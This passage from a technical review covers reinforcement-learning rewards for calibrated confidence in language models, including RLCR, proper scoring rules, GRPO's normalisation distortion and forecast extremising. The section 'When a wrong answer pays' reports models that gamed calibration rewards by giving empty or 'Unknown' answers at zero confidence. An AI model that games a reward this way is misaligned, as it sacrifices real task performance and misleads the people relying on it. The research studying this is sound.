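A second repair brought it down to 0.33. This repair scores the answer without its confidence rating, then rewards confidence if that score is above the recent average and penalizes it if the score is below. Both the reward and the penalty grow linearly with the stated confidence, so the best report is always 0 or 10, as with the linear score. The repair reduces overconfidence but doesn't reward honest probabilities.

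### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Damani and colleagues call their alternative reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it and states a confidence q. Its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, the same reward that Wu and colleagues reached by averaging over thresholds. Damani and colleagues prove that an honest report maximises the expected reward for any given answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, that expected reward is p², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

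Damani and colleagues trained one version of the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO without its usual division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can distort a proper score. The table compares the RLCR model with a model trained on the right-or-wrong reward, and with a separate model trained to judge that model's answers.

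| Training | Accuracy, familiar tests | Calibration error, familiar tests | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, original model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
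| Mathematics, right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, separate judge | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy. RLCR's reward accounts for most of the improvement on HotpotQA. The RLCR model's error was only 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip its analysis of uncertainty. Prompting the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR worked less well with Qwen3-8B, where its error was 0.23, compared with 0.36 under the right-or-wrong reward.

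The loss in accuracy can be larger. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with both rewards. RLCR lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 66.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it lowered accuracy from 59.5% to 52.1%, and calibration error fell only from 0.35 to 0.29.

Lee and Lee propose having the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, they penalise the squared gap between the two confidence levels, and when it is wrong, they penalise the squared confidence in the reasoning. The Llama model then reached 56.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.25. But the reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the best report for an answer with probability p of being right is p / (1 + p(1 − p)), so a model whose real probability is 70% scores best by stating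 58%. Calibration may therefore have improved partly because the reward pushes confidence down, which offsets the model's overconfidence.

### When a wrong answer pays

When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with a right-or-wrong reward and continued training it on the quadratic score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect. They avoided this collapse by applying the updates only to the analysis and the stated confidence, which kept accuracy at 62.0% with a calibration error of 0.08.

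RLCR solves the problem with its bonus of 1 for a right answer, but that bonus is not large enough for every proper score. With a log penalty, an honest report earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average. The table compares this with the quadratic penalty and with a quadratic penalty of twice the size.

| Chance that the answer is right | Quadratic | Double quadratic | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
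| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log penalty, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores higher than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. With the double quadratic penalty, the threshold is 50%.

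Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The reward supports both accuracy and calibration exactly when two conditions hold:

- For some function w(q) that is never negative, f′(q) = (1 − q)w(q) and g′(q) = −q·w(q). This makes the reward proper.
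- At the lowest possible confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

Savage's picture shows why the second condition is enough. The curve V(p) touches the line for report q at p = q, where its slope is f(q) − g(q). Since V is convex, its slope never falls as p rises. If the slope is not negative at the lowest confidence, it is not negative anywhere, so a better answer never has a lower expected score.

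With the log penalty and a bonus of 1, f(q) − g(q) is 1 + ln(q/(1 − q)), which falls without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite bonus is large enough. The designer can instead set a minimum confidence and shrink the penalty. With a minimum of 1/203, or about 0.5%, multiplying the log penalty by 0.19 is enough. Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward meeting the two conditions is a threshold-averaged reward plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

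Their experiments mostly match the theory. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question, and on a set of mathematics problems called DeepMath. The table gives the share of right answers:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
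| Bonus with quadratic penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Bonus with double quadratic penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Bonus with log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Bonus with reduced log penalty | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

With the double quadratic penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. It would produce this pattern if it gave up on questions it was likely to get wrong. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

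Damani and colleagues had found such a collapse only in an artificial task, where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the log penalty, it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while with the quadratic penalty it was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, their model trained with the log penalty still got 59.5% right. But the test questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, so the model may still have given up on questions with missing information.

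Rewards that meet both conditions can still lead to different reports if training stops before the model reaches the best report. Tan and colleagues tested a reward that, for a reported probability q, gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the real probability is 70%, reporting 90% lowers the average reward by 0.13, but reporting 50% lowers it by only 0.05. Under the quadratic penalty, both mistakes lower it by 0.04. In most of their experiments, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily produced less overconfident models. The choice of reward can also affect accuracy. With the logarithmic reward, the model got only 33.1% of the easy DeepMath problems right.

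### Learning from confidence levels the model rarely states

Training with a proper reward can correct a model's confidence reports only if the model sometimes samples better ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses before training. Reinforcement learning scores only the responses it samples, so the model gets little feedback on reports of low confidence.

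The update to each confidence level is provably proportional to how often the model states that level. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model reports 90% in 99 samples out of 100 and 30% in the remaining one. The average update toward the better report is then about 25 times smaller than if the model gave the two reports equally often. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower.

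Their fix, CalibSFT, trains the model to give a wider range of confidence reports before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence. For right answers, the target is halfway between the question's success rate and 100%, and for wrong answers it is halfway between the success rate and 0%. If the success rate is 30%, right answers get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%, so the average over all the sampled answers is still 30%. They then train on equal numbers of examples at each target level. Starting RLCR from this model lowered calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, with slightly higher accuracy on both.

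*ConfTuner* avoids sampling confidence levels altogether. If cᵢ is the model's probability of stating confidence i, the loss is

Σ cᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every confidence level therefore contributes to the loss, including those the model would rarely state. The loss is lowest on average when the model always states the level closest to its chance of being right. Because the answer is already fixed, the loss also gives no credit for choosing a worse one.

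The researchers trained each model on 2,000 HotpotQA answers, which took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table gives calibration errors before and after training, on HotpotQA and averaged over four other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other datasets, before | Other datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
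| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

After both models were trained with the same proper loss, Qwen's error on HotpotQA was ten times Llama's. Properness determines which report scores best, but not how close training gets to it. *ConfTuner* notes that the result also depends on the data, the model's architecture and how the optimisation goes.

### Confidence in several answers

A single confidence level doesn't show how likely each alternative to an answer is. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to models that give several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared gap between each confidence and the outcome. Every additional right answer raises the reward by more than the calibration penalty can lower it, so the model has no incentive to include deliberately wrong ones.

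Qwen3-8B, trained to give three answers at a time, averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per case on DDXPlus, a set of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. Sampling the single-answer RLCR model three times gave an average of 0.65. The three-answer model's first answer was less accurate, at 43% compared with 55% for the single-answer model, but both models were well calibrated on the first answer, with calibration errors of 0.01 and 0.02.

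Calibration was worse on a harder version of HotpotQA with one right answer per question. The calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. The model's three confidence levels tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among its three answers only 27% of the time. A well-calibrated model would have left most of the probability for answers it had not listed. Puri and colleagues found that the model did not explore enough during training to overcome this tendency.

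### What a calibrated report measures

The optimiser averages scores over many answers, so a trained model's reported confidence approaches the share of right answers among cases that the model treats alike. A model can also learn this share for another model's answers. *ConfTuner* trained Llama to state a confidence in GPT-4o's answers, and Llama's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.11, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o's own reports. Llama had learned to predict which answers would be right without access to GPT-4o's beliefs. The same skill could explain good calibration in a model's reports on its own answers.

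Some evidence suggests that training also draws on information the model already has. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model's activations at the point where it states its confidence. After calibration training, the activations were more clearly ordered from low to high confidence, and most of the change was in the later layers. The researchers suggest that the original model already contains a signal of its uncertainty, and that training improves how the model turns this signal into a stated number.

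If training changes only that last step, the model's other decisions may stay the same. In the RiskEval experiments, Wang and colleagues found models that stated informative confidence levels but ignored them when choosing whether to answer. Smolin and Wilder found a closer link in the most capable models, where the pattern they fitted to some kinds of decision and some subjects also predicted the models' choices in others. This worked much less well for weaker models. Repeating their test before and after calibration training would show whether a model's decisions change along with its reports.

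The averaging also covers only the training questions. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same HotpotQA question, the RLCR model's confidence levels for the different answers added up to about 100%, as they should when only one can be right. On unfamiliar datasets, the totals were often above 100%. A low calibration error on a new dataset can also be a coincidence. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward stated confidence between 85% and 100% on every dataset, and looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because about 90% of its answers were right.

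## A training algorithm that changes what the score rewards

A model trained on a proper score learns to report honestly only if the training algorithm preserves the differences between rewards. GRPO, one of the most widely used algorithms for reasoning models, rescales these differences before updating the model. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this rescaling makes models state extreme probabilities even though the score is proper.

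### One score, four algorithms

Bereket and Leskovec compared four algorithms that work in broadly the same way. The model samples several reports for each prompt, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for each report from its reward. It then makes reports with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The algorithms differ in how they compute the advantage. Both experiments used the log score as the reward.

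| Algorithm | Advantage | Calibration error, synthetic data | Calibration error, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) | Reward minus a critic's prediction of it | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) | Reward minus the average of the other samples | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| GRPO without division | Reward minus the group's average | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| GRPO | The same, divided by the group's standard deviation | 0.239 | 0.292 |

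The synthetic data had 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen chance of a "yes". A table of adjustable numbers stood in for the language model. For each category, it set the probability of reporting each whole percentage from 1% to 99%. Trained with GRPO, it learned to report 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and 1% for every category below. When true chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, this behaviour should give a calibration error of about 0.24, which is what the researchers measured.

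In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in human cells, which researchers checked against laboratory data. GRPO again produced extreme reports. Counting reports above 50% as "yes", all four models were right 67–68% of the time, so GRPO mainly damaged the probabilities. Those probabilities were also slightly worse at ranking likely effects above unlikely ones.

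The two versions of GRPO differ only in the division, so this comparison is strong evidence that the division causes the problem. The size of the error in the gene experiment depends partly on when training stopped. The GRPO model's reward on validation data began to fall early, but the researchers tested it at the same late step as the others to see where its predictions would settle.

### Division hides the size of a mistake

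Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model samples a group of two reports, 70% and 90%. Dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference between their scores into advantages of +1 and −1, so the size of the difference is lost.

| Report | Log score if the event happens | Log score if it does not | Average score | GRPO advantage if it happens | GRPO advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
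|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The report of 90% gains a little when the event happens and loses a lot when it does not, so its average score is lower. After division, the gain and the loss are the same size. Since the event happens more often than not, the algorithm reinforces the report of 90%. With groups of two and any strictly proper score, the algorithm on average reinforces the higher of two different reports whenever the event's chance is above 50%.

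In larger groups, the scores keep some information about their relative size. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's scores if the event happens and σ₀ the standard deviation if it does not. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the corresponding averages. Bereket and Leskovec show that the expected advantage of a report r is approximately

p · [S(r, 1) − μ₁]/σ₁ + (1 − p) · [S(r, 0) − μ₀]/σ₀.

Without the two standard deviations, this would be the expected score of r minus the group's average, and the honest report would be best. With them, the algorithm acts as if the event's odds were

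true odds × σ₀/σ₁.

A reporter that valued a point of score σ₀/σ₁ times as much when the event happened would make the same report.

### The feedback loop

If the model's reports are spread evenly from 1% to 99%, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and there is no distortion. The model therefore starts moving toward the true probability. As it does so, its reports bunch together around some value r. The log score has a slope of 1/r if the event happens and −1/(1 − r) if it does not, so a small spread s in the reports gives

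σ₁ ≈ s/r and σ₀ ≈ s/(1 − r).

Their ratio σ₀/σ₁ is r/(1 − r), and the odds the algorithm acts on are therefore the true odds times r/(1 − r). For an event with a 70% chance, the target moves as follows:

| Reports bunched near | Probability the algorithm acts on |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 84% | 93% |
| 93% | 97% |
| 97% | 99% |

When the reports reach 70%, the algorithm pulls them toward 84%, and when they reach 84%, the target has risen to 93%. The loop stops only at the highest report the model can make. The target is always higher than the current reports if the true probability is above 50%, and always lower if it is below 50%. This matches the jump from 1% to 99% in the synthetic experiment. If the true probability is exactly 50%, the target equals the current reports, whatever they are, so the algorithm does nothing to correct a model that gives a fair coin an 80% chance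 of landing heads.

The argument for this loop relies on several approximations. The formula assumes a large group and ignores the dependence between a group's average and its standard deviation. The table also assumes that the reports are close enough together for the score to be almost a straight line between them, and it leaves out a small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. That constant would matter only if the reports were nearly identical. The gene experiment used groups of just four, so the formula describes it only roughly, but the example with two reports needs no approximation and shows an effect in the same direction. Simulations by Bereket and Leskovec with groups of 1,000 also fit the loop. In these, GRPO's advantages were accurate when reports were evenly spread, favoured overconfident reports when most reports were around the true 70%,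 and favoured them more strongly when most reports were near 100%.

### Why another proper score does not help

In an appendix, Bereket and Leskovec find the same pattern for the quadratic score. They suggest that it holds for strictly proper scores more generally because these are concave, but leave the question open. When reports are bunched, properness alone is enough. If the true probability is r, the average score must peak at a report of r, so its slope there is zero:

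r · S′(r, 1) + (1 − r) · S′(r, 0) = 0.

The score's slope is therefore r/(1 − r) times as steep if the event does not happen as if it does. When reports are bunched near r, the standard deviation of the scores for each outcome is the spread of the reports multiplied by the steepness for that outcome, so σ₀/σ₁ is again r/(1 − r). This holds for any smooth proper score whose slopes are not zero at r.

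Dividing by the standard deviation then removes everything that distinguishes one proper score from another. If the event happens, each report's advantage is the report minus the group's average report, divided by the standard deviation of the group's reports. The sign is reversed if the event does not happen. The improper linear score would produce exactly the same advantages, which is why the reports move toward 0 or 1.

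### Forecasts with several outcomes

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to any number of outcomes. It proves that, as the group grows, the algorithm acts on probabilities proportional to each outcome's true probability divided by the sum of the small constant and the standard deviation of the scores when that outcome occurs. These equal the true probabilities only if all the standard deviations are equal.

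With several outcomes, the distortion can flatten the forecast instead of making it overconfident. Suppose the true probabilities are 60%, 25% and 15%, and the standard deviation of the sampled scores is twice as large for the first outcome as for each of the others. The algorithm then trains the model as if the probabilities were about 43%, 36% and 21%. Ye and colleagues prove that the forecast becomes sharper, or at least no flatter, if more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations. Because the standard deviations change as the model learns, no single objective describes all of training.

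They also tested the division on a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. The model searched date-stamped news articles to forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They trained four versions on 1,028 events, then scored 3,188 forecasts of 230 later events. Forecasts in an unusable format got the worst possible score.

| Training reward | Division | Unusable forecasts | Quadratic loss (lower is better) | Log score |
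|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Yes | 121 | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Quadratic | No | 3 | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Log | Yes | 10 | 0.779 | −2.127 |
| Log | No | 13 | 0.687 | −1.542 |

Unusable forecasts explain roughly half of the difference in quadratic loss between the first two versions. They explain almost none of the difference between the two log-reward versions, so that comparison better isolates the effect of the division. In both pairs, dropping the division significantly improved the usable forecasts but did not significantly change how often the top-ranked outcome was correct. The models trained with division were too confident, as in the experiments with two outcomes.

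The log reward had its own, smaller flaw. To keep the reward finite, the researchers scored any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. They show that this makes the score improper, because a forecaster who believes an outcome has a 0.05% chance can expect a higher score by reporting zero.

### A value that depends on the other reports

GRPO resembles a rank-dependent reporter in that it weights outcomes by something other than their probabilities. When an event has a probability of 70% and the reports cluster near that value, GRPO gives the event a weight of 84%. The comparison is only an analogy, and neither Bereket and Leskovec nor Ye and colleagues describe the effect as a violation of the independence axiom.

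A rank-dependent reporter can value a gamble from its payoffs and probabilities alone, but under GRPO the value of a report also depends on the other reports the model sampled. In groups of two, with a true probability of 70%, a report of 80% has an average advantage of +0.4 if the other report is 70% and −0.4 if it is 90%. If the other reports stayed fixed and the group were large, the algorithm would weight each outcome in proportion to its probability, as an expected-utility maximiser with different stakes in different outcomes would. The problem is that those stakes change with the group. This is closer to a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition on menus that Buchanan and Foster tested.

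With three outcomes, the algorithm's comparisons may not form a ranking at all. Suppose the outcomes are equally likely and the model samples two of these reports at a time:

| Report | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Under the log score, B beats A on outcomes 2 and 3, C beats B on outcomes 1 and 3, and A beats C on outcomes 1 and 2. GRPO therefore reinforces B over A, C over B, and A over C. All three have the same expected score, so a reporter that maximised expected score would be indifferent between them. A designer cannot correct for these preferences by measuring a utility function or a weighting curve, because they form a cycle that no fixed ranking of gambles can produce.

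### Why the division does less harm to right-or-wrong rewards

GRPO's division also changes the objective under a right-or-wrong reward, but not which answer is best. Davis and Recht (*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, 2025) work out what several algorithms maximise in this case. If t is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, the simplest algorithm maximises the average of t. A form of rejection sampling, which trains only on right answers, maximises roughly the average of ln t, and GRPO maximises roughly the average of arcsin √t.

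All of these functions rise with t, so a model that could answer every question correctly would do so under any of them. They differ in how much weight they give different questions. Under GRPO, a small increase in t counts about five times as much on a question where t is 1% as on one where t is 50%. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to t itself.

In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) show that developers can also choose such an objective and derive the algorithm from it. Some developers give more weight to hard questions by multiplying GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong answers. This is equivalent to maximising arcsin √t + √(t(1 − t)), which still rises with the model's success rate t, but only slightly on questions the model nearly always gets right.

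The best value for a probability report lies between 0 and 1, so changing the relative weight of the two outcomes moves that value, even when there is only one question.

GRPO can also leave a model overconfident for reasons other than the division. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained models with a right-or-wrong reward and measured the probability of the token that gave the final choice. GRPO improved accuracy but left this probability close to 100%. The researchers trace the problem to the models' behaviour before training, when at least 95% of sampled responses already gave the chosen option a probability above 99%. The algorithm had almost no responses with lower confidence to reinforce, so removing the division would probably not have helped.

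### The case for dividing

Developers divide by the standard deviation because it can make learning faster and more stable. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a question's objective curves less when the model nearly always answers it correctly or nearly always answers it incorrectly. Training can safely take larger steps on these questions. Their standard deviation is also small, so dividing by it makes the steps larger. Under simplifying assumptions, including that training on one question does not affect the others, this gives a better guarantee on the speed of learning.

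Their experiments partly support this. After 300 steps, division had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the training questions by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, though the gap later narrowed. It made no clear difference to a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that removing the division may be a disadvantage when it is important to learn from problems that only one sample gets right.

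The division can also help when the reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) describes training a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for using the required format. The format was correct in 76% of the model's outputs with the division and in none without it, although removing it lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Calibration rewards often come with a format reward too, so removing the division could cause the same problem there. But Ye and colleagues also penalised bad formatting, and their models produced very few unusable forecasts without the division.

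*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It argues that division helps when differences between rewards are reliable, but hurts by magnifying the noise when rewards are noisy and close together. Forecasting rewards are often noisy and close together, because a single event either happens or does not, and the sampled forecasts may differ by only a few percentage points.

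### What the calibration studies used

Several studies that trained models on proper scores left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) dropped it in one version of GRPO so that large errors would keep their full weight. They note that this is safer with the quadratic score than with an unbounded one, because no single reward can be extreme. Damani and colleagues followed them in dropping it for RLCR, and suggested that this might help with examples where the model is badly miscalibrated. The good calibration in these studies is therefore not evidence that the same rewards would work under standard GRPO.

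The distortion may be smaller when a model rates its own answers than when it forecasts an event. All forecasts of an event share one outcome, so the divisor depends on what happened. If a large group contains both right and wrong answers to a question, every sample has the same divisor, and its size depends little on chance. But if the model gives the same answer every time, its samples are all right or all wrong, and across many such questions the division distorts the reported confidence in the same way as it does for forecasts.

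To keep some of the stability of division, a developer could divide scores by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group. In a large batch, the divisor would hardly depend on any one outcome, so it would scale all the scores almost equally, and the honest report would still score best on average. Ge and colleagues tested this version with right-or-wrong rewards. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems, it did better than no division but worse than dividing within each group. Neither Bereket and Leskovec nor Ye and colleagues tried it with a proper score.

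## Correcting reports after they are given

Someone who cannot make honesty a reporter's best choice can still learn how the reporter distorts its probabilities and reverse the distortion after it answers. This does not change the reporter's incentives. Economists measure the distortion using events with known chances, such as dice rolls, while AI developers usually compare past forecasts with what happened.

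The economists' dice method estimates what the reporter believes, while the developers' outcome-based method estimates how often the event occurs. Suppose someone believes an event is 90% likely but reports 71%, and such events happen 70% of the time. The dice method would change the report to 90%, while the outcome-based method would leave it at about 70%.

### Measuring the distortion with dice

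The method in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* uses the same quadratic score for each person's reports about dice rolls and about other events. The researchers know the chances for the dice, so they can draw a curve from chances to reports, then read it backward to infer the person's beliefs about the other events. If someone reports 57% when the dice give a chance of 75%, and 61% when they give 80%, a report of 59% about a share price indicates a belief of about 77.5%.

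In an experiment by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, described in *Appendix D. Experimental Instructions of “A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians”*, participants first judged 100 statements about share prices. For each one, they saw a graph of a real share's price from January to June of an unnamed year and stated the probability that the price would end the year in a marked range. They then judged 20 statements about two ten-sided dice, such as that the roll would be between 1 and 25. A printed table listed the points for every whole percentage. For example, a report of 30% earned 5,100 points if the statement was true and 9,100 if it was false.

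One group received €1 per 500 points for a single statement drawn at random, up to €20. Two other groups received their total score divided by 60,000 in euros, so they could also earn up to €20, but at most 17 cents per statement. Spreading the payment across statements should reduce the distortion from ordinary risk aversion, but it should not help people who weight probabilities unevenly and consider each statement separately. The instructions for one of these two groups used the word "number" instead of "probability judgment", so comparing the two can show whether people respond to the payoffs or only to the word "probability".

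The instructions also explained the score with an example in which it snowed in 35 of 100 years. Reporting 30% every year would earn 770,000 points in total, and reporting 35% would earn 772,500. But the instructions added that a single statement had no right answer and that participants should choose what they liked best. This gave people more freedom to hedge than the Pittsburgh instructions, which said that accuracy gave the best chance of the prize.

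The paper concludes that the method is feasible. In its experiment with 93 participants, 15.3% of reports about known chances were exactly 50%. The dice chances were five percentage points apart, so a flat stretch from 43% to 57%, as in the example curve of Kothiyal and colleagues, would cover three of the 20 statements, or 15%. The match is suggestive but may be a coincidence, because people's curves differ.

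*Belief elicitation*, a later comparison of methods, found that correcting for risk aversion brought people's reports closer to additivity, where the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. But unpaid questions did as well as the paid methods on additivity and accuracy, so the correction may mostly fix distortions that the scoring rule itself causes.

### Why one curve covers many theories

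When a gamble has only two outcomes, most theories of choice share the rank-dependent formula, which gives the better outcome some weight W and the worse one 1 − W. Kothiyal and colleagues show that if the best report r is above 50% under the quadratic score, the event's weight is

W = r / [r + (1 − r) · U′(S(r, 1)) / U′(S(r, 0))],

where U′ is the value to the reporter of a little extra money on top of a given payment. The right-hand side depends on the report and the person but not on the event. A share price and a roll of dice that lead to the same report must therefore have the same weight, whether the person follows expected utility, rank-dependent utility or one of several theories of ambiguity.

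The dice method fails on the flat stretch, where a report of 50% matches a range of chances. Reports below 50% reveal only the weight a person gives to the event not happening, so *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* assumes that a person's beliefs in an event and in its opposite add up to 100%. Adding an extra point for one outcome, as Kothiyal and colleagues do, removes both problems.

Testing people with more dice cannot help when they treat unknown chances differently from known ones. For example, a risk-neutral reporter might think a share has a 60% to 80% chance of rising and judge each report by its worst case. It reports dice chances exactly, so its curve is a straight line, and its report of 60% for the share is left uncorrected even though its range is centred on 70%. Researchers can measure attitudes to ambiguity separately and correct for them. An experiment with newly listed shares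 in New York did this, and the corrected probabilities were well calibrated and close to market data.

The dice method also takes time, because each person has to answer many extra questions. A single correction for everyone may be enough. The Amsterdam researchers who reduced the penalties for low scores also tried adjusting the penalties separately for each participant, but this worked no better than one adjustment for everyone.

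### Cautious forecasts by language models

Language models that forecast events often seem to avoid extreme probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several agents search the news and forecast independently, a supervisor agent investigates their disagreements, and a formula adjusts the final probability. The paper reports that the underlying models hedge toward 50%. They gave forecasts of about 60% for events that seemed about 85% likely, and of 95% for outcomes that were already certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen.

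*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes questions from live prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Many of the models tested had small calibration errors across 1,367 events comprising 72,136 yes/no questions. But every model received the current market prices along with the news, so a model could be well calibrated just by staying close to the price. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models forecast on their own.

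On the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the AIA Forecaster and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. When two forecasters are this close in accuracy, correcting only one forecaster's reports could determine which looks better.

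### Stretching the odds

The AIA Forecaster uses Platt scaling, a method that John Platt introduced in 1999 for machine learning classifiers. It multiplies the log odds of a forecast by a constant, called the slope, and in its general form also adds a second constant. A slope above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising. Alur and colleagues use a slope of √3, or about 1.73, which Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proposed in 2022 for combining several forecasts. This is the same as raising the odds to the power 1.73:

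| Original forecast | Original odds | Corrected odds | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4.3 | 81% |
| 80% | 4 | 11 | 92% |
| 90% | 9 | 45 | 98% |
| 95% | 19 | 164 | 99.4% |

For a 70% forecast, the correction lowers the quadratic loss from 0.09 to 0.035 if the event happens and raises it from 0.49 to 0.66 if it doesn't. The correction therefore lowers the average loss only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time.

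Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on questions from ForecastBench. Before correction, the combined forecast had a quadratic loss of 0.1140, compared with 0.1199 for a single forecast picked at random. The table gives the loss after each correction. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve of any shape to past results.

| Correction | Constant fixed in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
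|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremised average of log odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling with the fixed slope reduced the loss by 5.6%, about as much as combining the forecasts had. Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Adjusting forecasts near 0% or 100% gains little, because moving from 95% to a correct 100% lowers the loss by only 0.0025.

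The extremised average uses the formula

log odds of the result = (d/n) · Σ log odds of forecast i,

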